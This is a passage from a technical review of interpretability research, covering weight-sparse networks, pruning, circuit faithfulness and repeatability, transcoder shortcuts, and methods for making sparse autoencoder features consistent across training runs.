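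They then replaced all 48 tables in GPT-2's attention and neuron layers. The errors accumulated, so they trained the nonzero weights further. The resulting model had a prediction loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained with sparse weights from the start. It needed less than 1% as much text, not counting the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2. The comparison model was much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, with about a third of its weights nonzero and no limit on its activations.

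The new units are not very sparse either. In the main comparison on one layer of GPT-2, the two tables together have half as many nonzero weights as the original. If the layer has about 770 units, as in Yan and colleagues' closer study of such layers, there are roughly 1,500 connections per unit. Nobody could read that many connections the way one can read the nine inputs of a neuron in a weight-sparse network.

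This approach also shares the non-uniqueness of SAEs, since many pairs of sparse tables can approximate the same $W$ about equally well. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units may depend on the starting point, the sample of text and the number of weights allowed. By contrast, the units in a network trained to be sparse are at least the ones the network uses.

### Deleting weights after training

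The least compute-intensive way to get a sparse network is to train a dense one and delete most of its weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes image classifiers easier to explain, using vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches the way a language model processes tokens. The main deletion method, Wanda, removes weights that are small or that multiply small activations. Zhang then retrained the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy.

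For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang extracted a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the classifier's decision when every other node was fixed at its average. A circuit can be smaller because it reproduces the decision less well, so Zhang compared circuits that reproduced it equally well. Fixing nodes at their averages can also make a transformer amplify the remaining ones, which helps some models more than others, so Zhang limited this effect.

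| | Dense | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in an average circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Surviving weights in an average circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Pruning greatly increased the network's modularity gap, which measures how much better the weights divide into separate groups than they would if they were shuffled. The circuits also contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. They used as many nodes as the dense model's circuits and a slightly larger share of the remaining weights, and they overlapped with each other at least as much.

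The dense model's circuits contain what each of the classifier's decisions depends on. Zhang tested this by deleting 70% of the weights without retraining, then restoring only those in the dense model's circuit for one object. The deletion cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit returned it to 92%. Across all objects, restoring an object's own circuit recovered 93% of the classifier's lost confidence in that object. Restoring the same number of weights from other objects' circuits or from random nodes recovered at most 42%.

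The evidence that pruning makes circuits larger is weaker than the evidence that it fails to make them smaller. With a random tenth of nodes fixed at their average activations, the dense classifier kept 76% of its accuracy, networks with 70% of their weights deleted kept about half, and networks with 90% deleted kept almost none. Because pruned networks are this fragile, their circuits may need extra nodes just to work when all other nodes are fixed at their averages. When Zhang instead replaced the nodes outside the circuit with their activations on different images, the circuits of one network with 90% of its weights deleted no longer differed clearly in size from the dense network's.

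Retraining also changes a network, even without pruning. When Zhang retrained a dense classifier in the same way without deleting anything, its circuits became slightly larger. Its neurons also became worse at telling objects apart, and this change was larger than the one pruning caused. A study that compared a pruned and retrained network only with the original could easily mistake these effects for effects of sparsity.

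### Why the timing might matter

Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparsity if it is sparse during training, whereas pruning removes weights after the computation is organised. Suppose a dense network represents the concept "alligator" across ten neurons. Deleting most of their connections still leaves the concept spread over all ten. Retraining can adjust the remaining weights, but it starts from this arrangement, and nothing in particular pushes it to gather the concept in one place.

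Gao and colleagues reduce the number of connections while the network is still learning. Most of their models spend the second half of training at full sparsity, and deleted connections can come back. Training can therefore move a concept into fewer neurons and use the freed connections for something else.

The results of Yan and colleagues complicate this explanation because they imposed sparsity after training and still got circuits with fewer edges. Zhang points out that their method creates new units, while pruning keeps the old ones. If the problem is that dense training spreads concepts over too many neurons, new units might solve it even after training. But Yan and colleagues mainly counted edges, and that kind of measure also made Zhang's pruned circuits look simpler.

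The same doubt applies to the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues reported. The single-weight test is better evidence that training with sparse weights changes how a network works, because it excludes the zeros and still shows more interpretable weights in the sparse models.

No experiment has yet varied only when the weights are made sparse. Gao and colleagues studied language models with as few as one weight in a thousand remaining, while Zhang studied image classifiers with at least one in ten. The models also differed in width, and only Gao and colleagues limited the activations. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would show whether its circuits need fewer nodes.

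## Whether circuits pruned from weight-sparse networks are faithful and repeatable

Most of the evidence about how weight-sparse networks work comes from small circuits that researchers prune out of them. Pruning selects a few nodes that do well on one task, but it does not require them to work as they do in the full network.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) used simple English stories to repeat the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, then compared the pruned circuits with the networks they came from.

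### A mostly successful replication

Drori trained one dense model and three sparse ones, each with two layers. The sparse models kept between one weight in 64 and one in 500. There were three tasks:

- Choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- Choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name.
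- Decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, while Gao and colleagues reported a sixteenfold reduction in edges, which sparse networks have fewer of anyway. The replication therefore suggests that sparse networks also need fewer nodes, provided the circuits accurately show what the networks do.

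The circuits also looked readable. In the punctuation circuit, for example, one node is positive on question words such as "do" and negative on pronouns such as "you". An attention head gives more weight to earlier words. If it gives 0.6 to the first word and 0.4 to the second, "do you" produces 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" produces −0.2, so the sign shows whether the sentence is a question.

### A circuit for a task the network never learned

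Drori then changed the first task so that the right word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. "When rita went to the woods, when" is ungrammatical, and training gave the network no reason to learn this pattern. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95%. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar result.

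The network does distinguish male names from female ones, so pruning only had to create a link from gender to the wrong words. Even 1,000 nodes contain about $10^{57}$ different sets of 30, which gives pruning many candidate circuits. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit is three times as large as the real one. But nobody knows in advance how many nodes a real behaviour takes, so the size of a single circuit does little to show whether it is nonsense.

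Drori also points to earlier work in which similar methods found good image classifiers inside networks with random weights. A reader objected in the comments that you could also find a usable screw by searching through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, and that this wouldn't prove a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. The objection is fair, and circuits in trained networks may well be genuine. But if pruning can also succeed where there is nothing to find, good task performance isn't enough to show that a circuit is genuine.

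### Nodes that change their role

A node's activation depends on the nodes that feed it. When pruning sets most of those to zero, the node may respond to different things than before.

Drori found several nodes that behaved differently in the pruned model and the original, so labels based on the pruned model would have described them wrongly. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. In a pruned circuit for the "him" or "her" task, another node tracked the gender of the first name and lowered the score for "him" when that name was female. In the original model, that node's activation at the end of the sentence did not depend on the first name. A third node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

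Pruning can also change attention. For the "he" or "she" task, one circuit used a single attention head, which in the original model attends mainly to the name. The circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so every token got the same weight. In "when leo ran to the beach," the name is one of seven tokens, counting the comma, so it gets a seventh of the attention instead of most of it. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive on other tokens, but it omits how the original model attends to the name.

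### One network pruned a hundred times

Drori's most direct test of repeatability used the sparse model with 3,072 channels and the "him" or "her" task. Every sentence used for pruning had two names of opposite gender. Two rules then give the right answer every time, and they come apart only when the names have the same gender:

| | Leo, then Mia | Rita, then Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pronoun | him | her |
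| Rule 1: match the first name | him | her |
| Rule 2: choose the opposite of the second name's gender | him | him |

The full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same. A network that followed the second rule would have been wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence, so the full network must have relied mainly on the first name.

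Drori pruned this network 100 times, changing only the order of the sentences and the random starting values of the numbers that switch nodes on or off, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a task loss below 0.15. All 77 did well on sentences like those used for pruning. But many gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, so they were following the second rule. Drori doesn't report exactly how many, but the histogram has a large spike at zero.

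Someone who pruned the network only once could have got either circuit and would have had no reason to doubt it. The two rules are interchangeable on the sentences used for pruning, as Monday's and Tuesday's weight were for the lasso, and the random start partly determines which rule survives. The consequences are worse than in the lasso example because the two circuits give opposite answers to new sentences.

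Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning set would distinguish these two rules. But this works only for ambiguities someone has already thought of, and a less artificial task could have many more.

The second rule may describe part of what the network does. If the network used only the first name, it should do about equally well on both kinds of sentence, so the drop from 89% to 81% may mean that the second name has a small influence. Pruning could then have isolated a minor part of the computation and made it look like the whole.

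### How the wrong nodes can give the right answer

The first explanation involves layer normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales each activation to a fixed size. Suppose that, just before the last such step, 20 nodes each contribute 0.5 in the direction that favours the right word, and the whole activation has length 20. After rescaling to length 1, their combined contribution of 10 becomes 10/20 = 0.5. Suppose pruning then keeps only two of these nodes and removes most of everything else, leaving an activation of length 1.5. The two nodes contribute 1 in total, which rescaling turns into 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The circuit now favours the right word more strongly than the full network did, even though it keeps only a tenth of the nodes that favoured that word.

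Drori checked this by recording how much the original network rescaled each activation and applying the same factors in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute only 1/20 = 0.05. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Fixing the scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved their answers on same-gender sentences in the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, made them worse in the model with 1,024. Luck with the pruning settings may have played a part. Drori chose the best settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so the runs were not fully independent.

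A member of the group that developed parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, offered another explanation in the comments. A search that can remove many nodes can pick ones whose effects cancel. Suppose four nodes contribute 3, 1, 5 and −5 to the network's preference for "her", for a total of 4. Removing the last two leaves the total at 4, so a circuit of the first two looks complete, even though removing only the third node would change the total to −1. Leaving out the last two would do little harm if they cancelled on every input, but they need only cancel on the sentences used for pruning.

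The commenter proposes testing a circuit against an adversary. The circuit's nodes stay on, and the adversary chooses which other nodes to remove to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, it would remove the node contributing 5 and keep the one contributing −5, and the circuit would fail. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise on each input and break even a faithful circuit. The commenter expects this test would also remove the need to fix the scale of layer normalisation.

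In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used adversarial ablation when decomposing the weights of a language model with about 67 million parameters. They report in a post about the work that the adversary seemed important for identifying which parts mattered to an output, and that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. That conclusion favours their own method, and their model was not weight-sparse. But the worry about cancellation applies to any method that removes many parts at once and measures only the final output.

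### How much of this applies to the original circuits?

Drori replaced removed nodes with zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activations. In Drori's experiments, zeros usually gave much smaller circuits, so Drori used them from then on. In hindsight, averages might have given more faithful circuits, but matching a pronoun to a name would have taken about 100 nodes. A commenter who had run similar experiments reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits than zeros. Nobody has explained the difference. The commenter also thought the evidence was very clear that nodes and attention patterns behave differently after pruning.

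In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that existing measures of a circuit's faithfulness were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network. A high score therefore partly reflects the choice of ablation, and a low score might too.

Some of the failures could still occur with averages. If every key in an attention head is fixed at the same average, every token gets the same score and the head again spreads its attention evenly, unless it also takes position into account. Using averages also doesn't help distinguish two rules that agree on every pruning sentence. But Drori did not rerun the 100 prunings with averages, so it is unknown how often using them would lead to the wrong rule.

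The models were also small, and the tasks used only ten names. Gao and colleagues' best-tested circuit, whose bracket-counting method is flawed, correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model, whereas Drori's circuits for the second rule failed that kind of test. Each circuit in the original paper needs its own check, because one circuit passing doesn't show that the others would.

Drori looked for a general check but didn't find a satisfactory one. In one attempt, Drori removed each node in turn from the full model, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly. However, many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects they only keep activations within their normal range, in which case leaving them out of an explanation might be reasonable.

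Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. This is right about the networks themselves, but the claim that sparse networks have smaller circuits depends on this kind of pruning. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits. The single-weight tests in the last section are less vulnerable to these problems because they remove one weight at a time from an otherwise complete network, so a search cannot find removals whose effects cancel.

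### A pruning method with consistent results

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) got much more consistent circuits from Llama 3.2-1B, a dense Meta model. They pruned it with five seeds for the task of completing text like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The circuits performed similarly and kept much the same attention heads, and pruning removed similar shares of each layer.

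Their method replaces a removed node's activation with its activation on an altered prompt that has a different answer. For a sentence about a war that began in 1950, the altered prompt might say 1901. During the search, each node has a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and its activation is

$$h = m\,h_{\text{original}} + (1-m)\,h_{\text{altered}}.$$

A node with $m = 0$ therefore passes on information about the wrong prompt, which the circuit has to overcome, whereas using a zero or an average only removes information. Haider and colleagues argue that zeros and averages create unusual activations, so pruning may build a new solution instead of finding the existing one. Their search also penalises differences between the circuit's full set of predicted probabilities and the network's, so getting one answer right isn't enough.

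These precautions may explain the consistency, but the study doesn't isolate their effect. The model was also dense and far larger than Drori's, and the comparison between seeds was coarser. The Llama circuit described in detail keeps 58 of the model's 512 heads. Two random sets of that size would share only six or seven, so close agreement on heads is well beyond chance. But heads are a coarse unit, since each contains many channels. For neurons, Haider and colleagues compare only how many survive in each layer, so two circuits could match on this measure without sharing any neurons.

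They also tested consistency on only one task, without prompts designed to distinguish rules that give the same answers on the training examples. Drori's 77 circuits would also have looked consistent if tested only on how well they chose pronouns for names of opposite gender.

On the same task in GPT-2, Haider and colleagues' circuit kept far fewer neurons than the circuit from an earlier method that removes edges, and it was right slightly more often. But the smaller circuit had a drawback here as well, because its predicted probabilities were further from the full network's, with a divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.17.

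### A shortcut that new seeds might not reveal

Drori's reruns exposed the problem because different seeds led to different rules. Rerunning the method won't expose a wrong explanation if the objective favours the same one every time. An example comes from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use sparse latents to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of only one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of all later layers.

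Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. It does this in two steps:

1. The first layer has four neurons. One calculates $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, which is 1 if only $a$ is true and 0 otherwise. The others do the same for $b$, $c$ and $d$.
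2. A neuron in the second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It gives 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if not.

The per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output exactly, but under enough sparsity pressure it used no latents in the second layer. Instead, eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting circuit therefore has one step instead of the network's two. Removing the second layer's neuron from the real network destroys the answer, even though the transcoder uses no latent there.

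The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Under a TopK rule, an active latent counts once however many layers it writes to. Other versions penalise the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a latent writes to four layers with vectors of length 1, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate latents would have a total penalty of 4. Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer separately, which would remove this advantage. A commenter who tried this on another language model saw little change in how latents were distributed over the layers, so the advantage may not be the whole cause.

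Evidence from real language models is less direct. On GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods produced different explanations of how the model continues a common software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer explanation included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also responded to unrelated lists. Adjusting these latents made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer explanation had no equivalent latents and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

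Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may really have memorised it, and that the extra steps may be an artefact of the per-layer version. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different developers, so some of the disagreement could come from differences in training. Per-layer transcoders are not always reliable either. An earlier article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes simple cases in which a transcoder reproduces a network's outputs by a different mechanism.

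The toy result also led to a disagreement about what faithfulness should mean. A commenter, apparently Drori, cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it gave wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than 1 and −1. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more, since two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. On either view, Drori's circuits for the second rule are unfaithful. The evenly spread attention head is a harder case, because it would fail the narrower test only if some new sentence, perhaps one with two names, made the circuit and the network disagree.

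### Training the network again

Drori's 100 circuits all came from one trained network, and the five Llama circuits also came from a single network. No published study appears to have trained a weight-sparse network several times with new seeds and compared the circuits. Such a study would first have to separate differences between networks from the differences that pruning creates within one network, which Drori found to be large. It would also have to compare the circuits by what they do, because neurons with the same number in separately trained networks don't correspond. Without such a study, we don't know whether a second network trained on the same Python code would also judge nested lists by the average number of opening brackets, or would learn to count them.

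## Methods for making sparse features agree across trainings

Researchers have tested remedies for SAEs but not for weight-sparse networks. The results are hard to rank because the studies use different networks, dictionary sizes and measures of agreement, and because a remedy has more room to help if the original SAEs agreed poorly.

### Restricting the dictionary

The seed matters most when many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, so one remedy is to allow fewer dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each decoder vector to lie in the convex hull of the activations, meaning that it must be a weighted average of activations the network produces. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made dictionaries from different runs more similar. However, Fel and colleagues worked on vision models, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method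 on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

The restriction can't remove every ambiguity. On the circle that represents the time of day, latents for midnight, 8 am and 4 pm are averages of real activations, but so are latents for 4 am, noon and 8 pm.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead added a penalty on the SAE's own weights to the loss:

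$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\right)$$

Their SAEs for language models keep every decoder vector at length 1, so the second term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. As a result, many latents shrink to zero.

They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. The penalty raised the share of latents in common from under 2% to about 35% under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires both encoder and decoder vectors to match. But these percentages exclude collapsed latents, and the penalty collapsed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 latents when 40 were active at a time. The number of repeatable latents may therefore have only about doubled, from roughly 330 (2% of 16,384) to 600 (35% of 1,699).

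The dictionary's smaller size may explain most of the gain. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one. Their ordinary SAEs were also a weak baseline. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues, using a dictionary half the size, found 64% of latents stable on the same small model.

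### Changing what the SAE is trained to do

Wang and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and train the SAE to reconstruct the activation as well as possible from the first few alone, then from a longer list, and so on. Differences in order don't count as inconsistency, but imposing an order can also determine the latents' directions. For example, two surveyors mapping a long, narrow field could use any two perpendicular axes. If the first axis alone has to capture as much of the variation in position as possible, both will run it along the length of the field. The rule wouldn't help in a circular field, where position varies equally in every direction. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this method as one that improves consistency.

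They also tested a related type, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. On GPT-2, 72% of its latents reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for ordinary TopK, but explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. In another experiment, they changed the reconstruction error to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This reduced the number of unstable latents but made reconstruction much worse.

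Nelson and colleagues began by defining what two runs should agree on. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, including their sparsity rules, and let $D$ and $D'$ be their dictionaries. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if, given unlimited data, there is some matrix $\Pi$ that reorders the latents and may flip their signs, such that

$$\lVert f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\rVert\le\epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D-D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert\le\epsilon_D$$

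for almost every activation $x$. Both the codes and the dictionaries therefore have to agree, to within the errors $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$. Nelson and colleagues prove that these errors shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, provided that latents occur in varied combinations and amounts, and that the dictionary has a property they call approximate restricted isometry:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

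Here $z$ can be any code that uses only the latents active on at least one of two randomly chosen inputs. Suppose two of those latents have a similarity of 0.9. A code with 1 on one and −1 on the other has squared length 2, but its reconstruction has squared length only 0.2, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.9. The two latents nearly cancel, so the SAE could add some of one and remove as much of the other without changing the reconstruction much. A smaller $\delta$ allows less of this substitution.

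To reduce $\delta$, the proposed SAE penalises the squared similarities between the decoder vectors of the latents with the $2k$ largest scores on each input. It also uses a TopK rule that allows negative amounts, and one version adds the five-step encoder discussed earlier.

The full proposal had mixed results on real networks. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative amounts raised the overlap between the latents active in two runs from 0.40 to 0.63, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.53. On DINOv2, a vision model, negative amounts made almost no difference to the overlap and the penalty raised it from 0.52 to 0.59, though the dictionaries became slightly less similar. The penalty does seem to make the codes easier to determine in principle. When Nelson and colleagues ignored the encoder on Pythia and selected latents with a slower search, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47.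 But the theorem applies to SAEs that reconstruct almost perfectly, so it doesn't guarantee much about these, which had errors of roughly 0.18.

### Solving for each code

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removed the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, searches for the best code for each activation, both during and after training. To see what one update does in the three-colour network, suppose the dictionary already contains the right directions for red, green and blue, and the activation contains one unit each of red and green.

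1. Starting from zero, the method looks for the amounts $a_j\ge 0$ that minimise $\frac{1}{2}\lVert x-\sum_j a_jd_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j$. This is a lasso problem. Each step moves the amounts so as to reduce the error, subtracts a little for the penalty and sets negative values to zero, with some momentum from the step before. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, red and green go from 0 to 0.27, then to 0.49, and settle at 0.80. Blue stays at zero.
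2. The L1 penalty has shrunk both amounts, so the method drops it and solves again using only the latents that are already active. Red and green rise to 1, the correct answer.
3. For each active latent, it finds the most similar other active latent. If their similarity $s$ is above a margin $\mu$, it adds a penalty based on $(s-\mu)^2$. Red and green have a similarity of −0.5, so there is nothing to add.
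4. It holds the amounts fixed, adjusts the decoder vectors to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, and rescales them to length 1. Here the reconstruction is perfect, so they don't move.

The half-strength amounts from a one-pass encoder would instead make the update turn the red and green vectors towards each other. Inputs containing red and blue would pull the red vector the other way, but the pulls cancel only if the two pairs are equally common. Poor codes can therefore spoil a correct dictionary, which is the problem Choi and colleagues set out to fix.

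ConSDL recovered the features and their amounts almost perfectly in all 16 settings of a test on artificial data. The data had 768 dimensions, between 3,072 and 12,288 features, and about 60 features active at a time. In some settings all features were equally common, and in others a few were much more common than the rest. The features TopK found had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 equally common features, but 0.18 when there were 12,288, which is close to what random directions would get.

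Solving for better codes after training didn't make up for a bad dictionary. When Choi and colleagues tried it on the TopK SAE with 3,072 latents, the correlation between the SAE's amounts and the true ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95. The correlation stayed at 0.05 for the TopK SAE with about 9,000 latents, whose dictionary was already poor.

Tests on real activations compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models, at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL's matched decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of the other six. The activations of its matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78, which is 35.9% higher. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, ConSDL's similarity was 1.9% higher and its correlation was 13.3% higher. ConSDL therefore mainly improves how consistently latents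 activate across runs, since at least one older method learned dictionaries that were nearly as similar.

Reconstruction was about as good as with the other methods, and so was sparse probing on most tests. But the method needs more computation. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training takes 10.45 microseconds per token, compared with 1.05 for TopK. For 500 million tokens, that is about an hour and a half instead of nine minutes, not counting the time needed to run the language model. Using the finished dictionary takes about 22 times as long as with TopK, because every new activation requires another search. The models were all small, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

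Features that agreed between seeds could still change with dictionary size. A small ConSDL dictionary for the vision model CLIP had a latent for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large, with four times as many active latents, had six related latents for traits such as fur, tails and muzzle shape. Ordinary TopK and L1 SAEs had almost the same retriever latent at both sizes.

### Combining several runs

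If some latents appear in nearly every run, it should be possible to collect them. Gerasimov and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Go through all their latents and keep each one only if its similarity to every latent kept so far is below 0.7.
3. For each latent in this pool, calculate the share of the SAEs that contain a match for it.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest shares, and train it briefly on about two million tokens.

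This resembles stability selection for the lasso, with SAEs in place of random halves of the data. On GPT-2, the new SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one, even with a modest number of source SAEs, and explained nearly as much variance. Its average readability score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE, as expected given that stable latents score higher in general. Most of the compute goes to training the source SAEs, and the final training adds very little.

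Counting votes can also fail as it did for the lasso. If a network represents the time of day as a circle and each run divides the circle differently, each latent appears in only a small share of runs, and the pool may leave the concept out even though every run found it. A result from the final stage of training is consistent with this problem. Before that stage, every selected latent had appeared in at least about 30% of runs. Afterwards, some had moved to directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that such directions can be useful for reconstruction and aren't just random artefacts.

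Other methods make the runs depend on each other from the start. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Another method trains SAEs one after the other, passing on only the latents that matter most to the language model's predictions. It arrived at a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000.

Gadgil and colleagues (2025) combine SAEs from different seeds into an ensemble rather than trying to remove the differences between them. They either pool all the latents (bagging) or train each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct (boosting). Pooling keeps latents that only one run found, but it gives people many more latents to interpret. Eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each, 64 of them active at a time, would produce an ensemble with 131,072 latents and 512 active at a time, many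 of them near-copies.

### Training on the network's own text

Cho and colleagues (2025) change the training data instead of the SAE. They argue that text from outside sources can be partly unfamiliar to the language model, so they train SAEs on text generated by the model itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite them as reporting better agreement between seeds.

Narrower text doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve agreement across seeds. In the informal experiments on GPT-2, SAEs trained on children's stories agreed about as well as SAEs trained on web pages. The benefit of training on a model's own writing is therefore probably not just that the writing is less varied and leaves the SAE fewer concepts to divide up. The more practical drawback of this method is that a model may seldom write unprompted about the rare behaviours that safety researchers want to find.

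### Perfect agreement on a useless dictionary

Agreement between runs does not show that the features are real. If every laboratory used the same published list of random directions as its dictionary and trained only the encoder, any two runs would have a dictionary similarity of exactly 1. If the laboratories also solved for the codes, as ConSDL does, the codes would agree too. But the directions would have nothing to do with the network. Using the same seed would be an even easier way to produce agreement, and that agreement would be no better as evidence.

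Tests of reconstruction and causal editing would detect some of this. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse than ordinary SAEs on both, but not on probing with a single latent.

A method can also raise its score by accident, for example by learning many copies of the same latent. If two runs each have a hundred copies of a latent for commas, all hundred will find an excellent match. A hundred different latents would be much harder to reproduce. Choi and colleagues found this when they removed parts of their method:

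| | CLIP: similarity between runs | CLIP: duplicate latents | Pythia-160M: similarity between runs | Pythia-160M: duplicate latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 |
| With refitting (step 2) | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| With similarity penalty (step 3) | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

Each dictionary has 12,288 latents. The full method scores lower than refitting alone on both networks, but its dictionary is better because almost none of its latents are duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed duplicates before comparing runs, the score for refitting alone fell, while the full method's score stayed high. On Pythia, the two versions without refitting failed because most of their latents were never active.

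Agreement needs support from evidence that the features are right, and the best such evidence comes from artificial data. ConSDL recovered known features where other methods failed. Across all the methods and settings that Choi and colleagues tried, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. Some of that correlation probably comes from the settings, since an easy problem raises both scores for every method. The methods tested also don't fix the answer in advance or push runs towards each other. High agreement is weaker evidence of correct features for a method that does either, such as training several SAEs to match.

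SAEs can recover features well without agreeing very closely across trainings, as Song and colleagues showed using SAEs with spare latents. Making the spare latents agree would raise the agreement score without recovering any new features.

More consistent latents have shown little sign of better causal effects. On SAEBench's test of removing misleading associations, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.381 on Pythia-160M, while Nelson and colleagues' three alternatives scored between 0.293 and 0.348. On the same kind of test on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE scored 0.258, compared with 0.269 for an ordinary one. Chanin found this benchmark unreliable, so the lower scores don't show that the methods do harm.

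Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's decoder vector to the network's activations as it generated text, then asked a language model whether the text had moved towards the latent's description. This worked in 6.3% of attempts with ordinary SAEs and 13.0% with the weight penalty. However, they could only test latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAEs had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0%, and chance could easily explain the difference from 6.3%.

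Choi and colleagues didn't report interventions of this kind on real networks. ConSDL has the strongest case for recovering features in data that fit its assumptions, but until someone runs those interventions, there is no direct evidence that its latents are closer to what a language model uses.

### The case for keeping several dictionaries

Some researchers think consistency is the wrong goal, because an SAE is a practical way of breaking up activations and needn't be the only one. Song and colleagues describe this view in order to answer it. Other work has found that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network behaviour. For a concept with more than one dimension, a method that makes every run produce the same set of latents may only hide equally good alternatives.

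Differences between runs also improve coverage. A dictionary built only from latents that recur across runs would leave out the interpretable ones that Paulo and Belrose found in a single run. Song and colleagues themselves warn that features for minority groups or for languages with little text may be less consistent because they are rare, so researchers who favour consistent features could overlook them.

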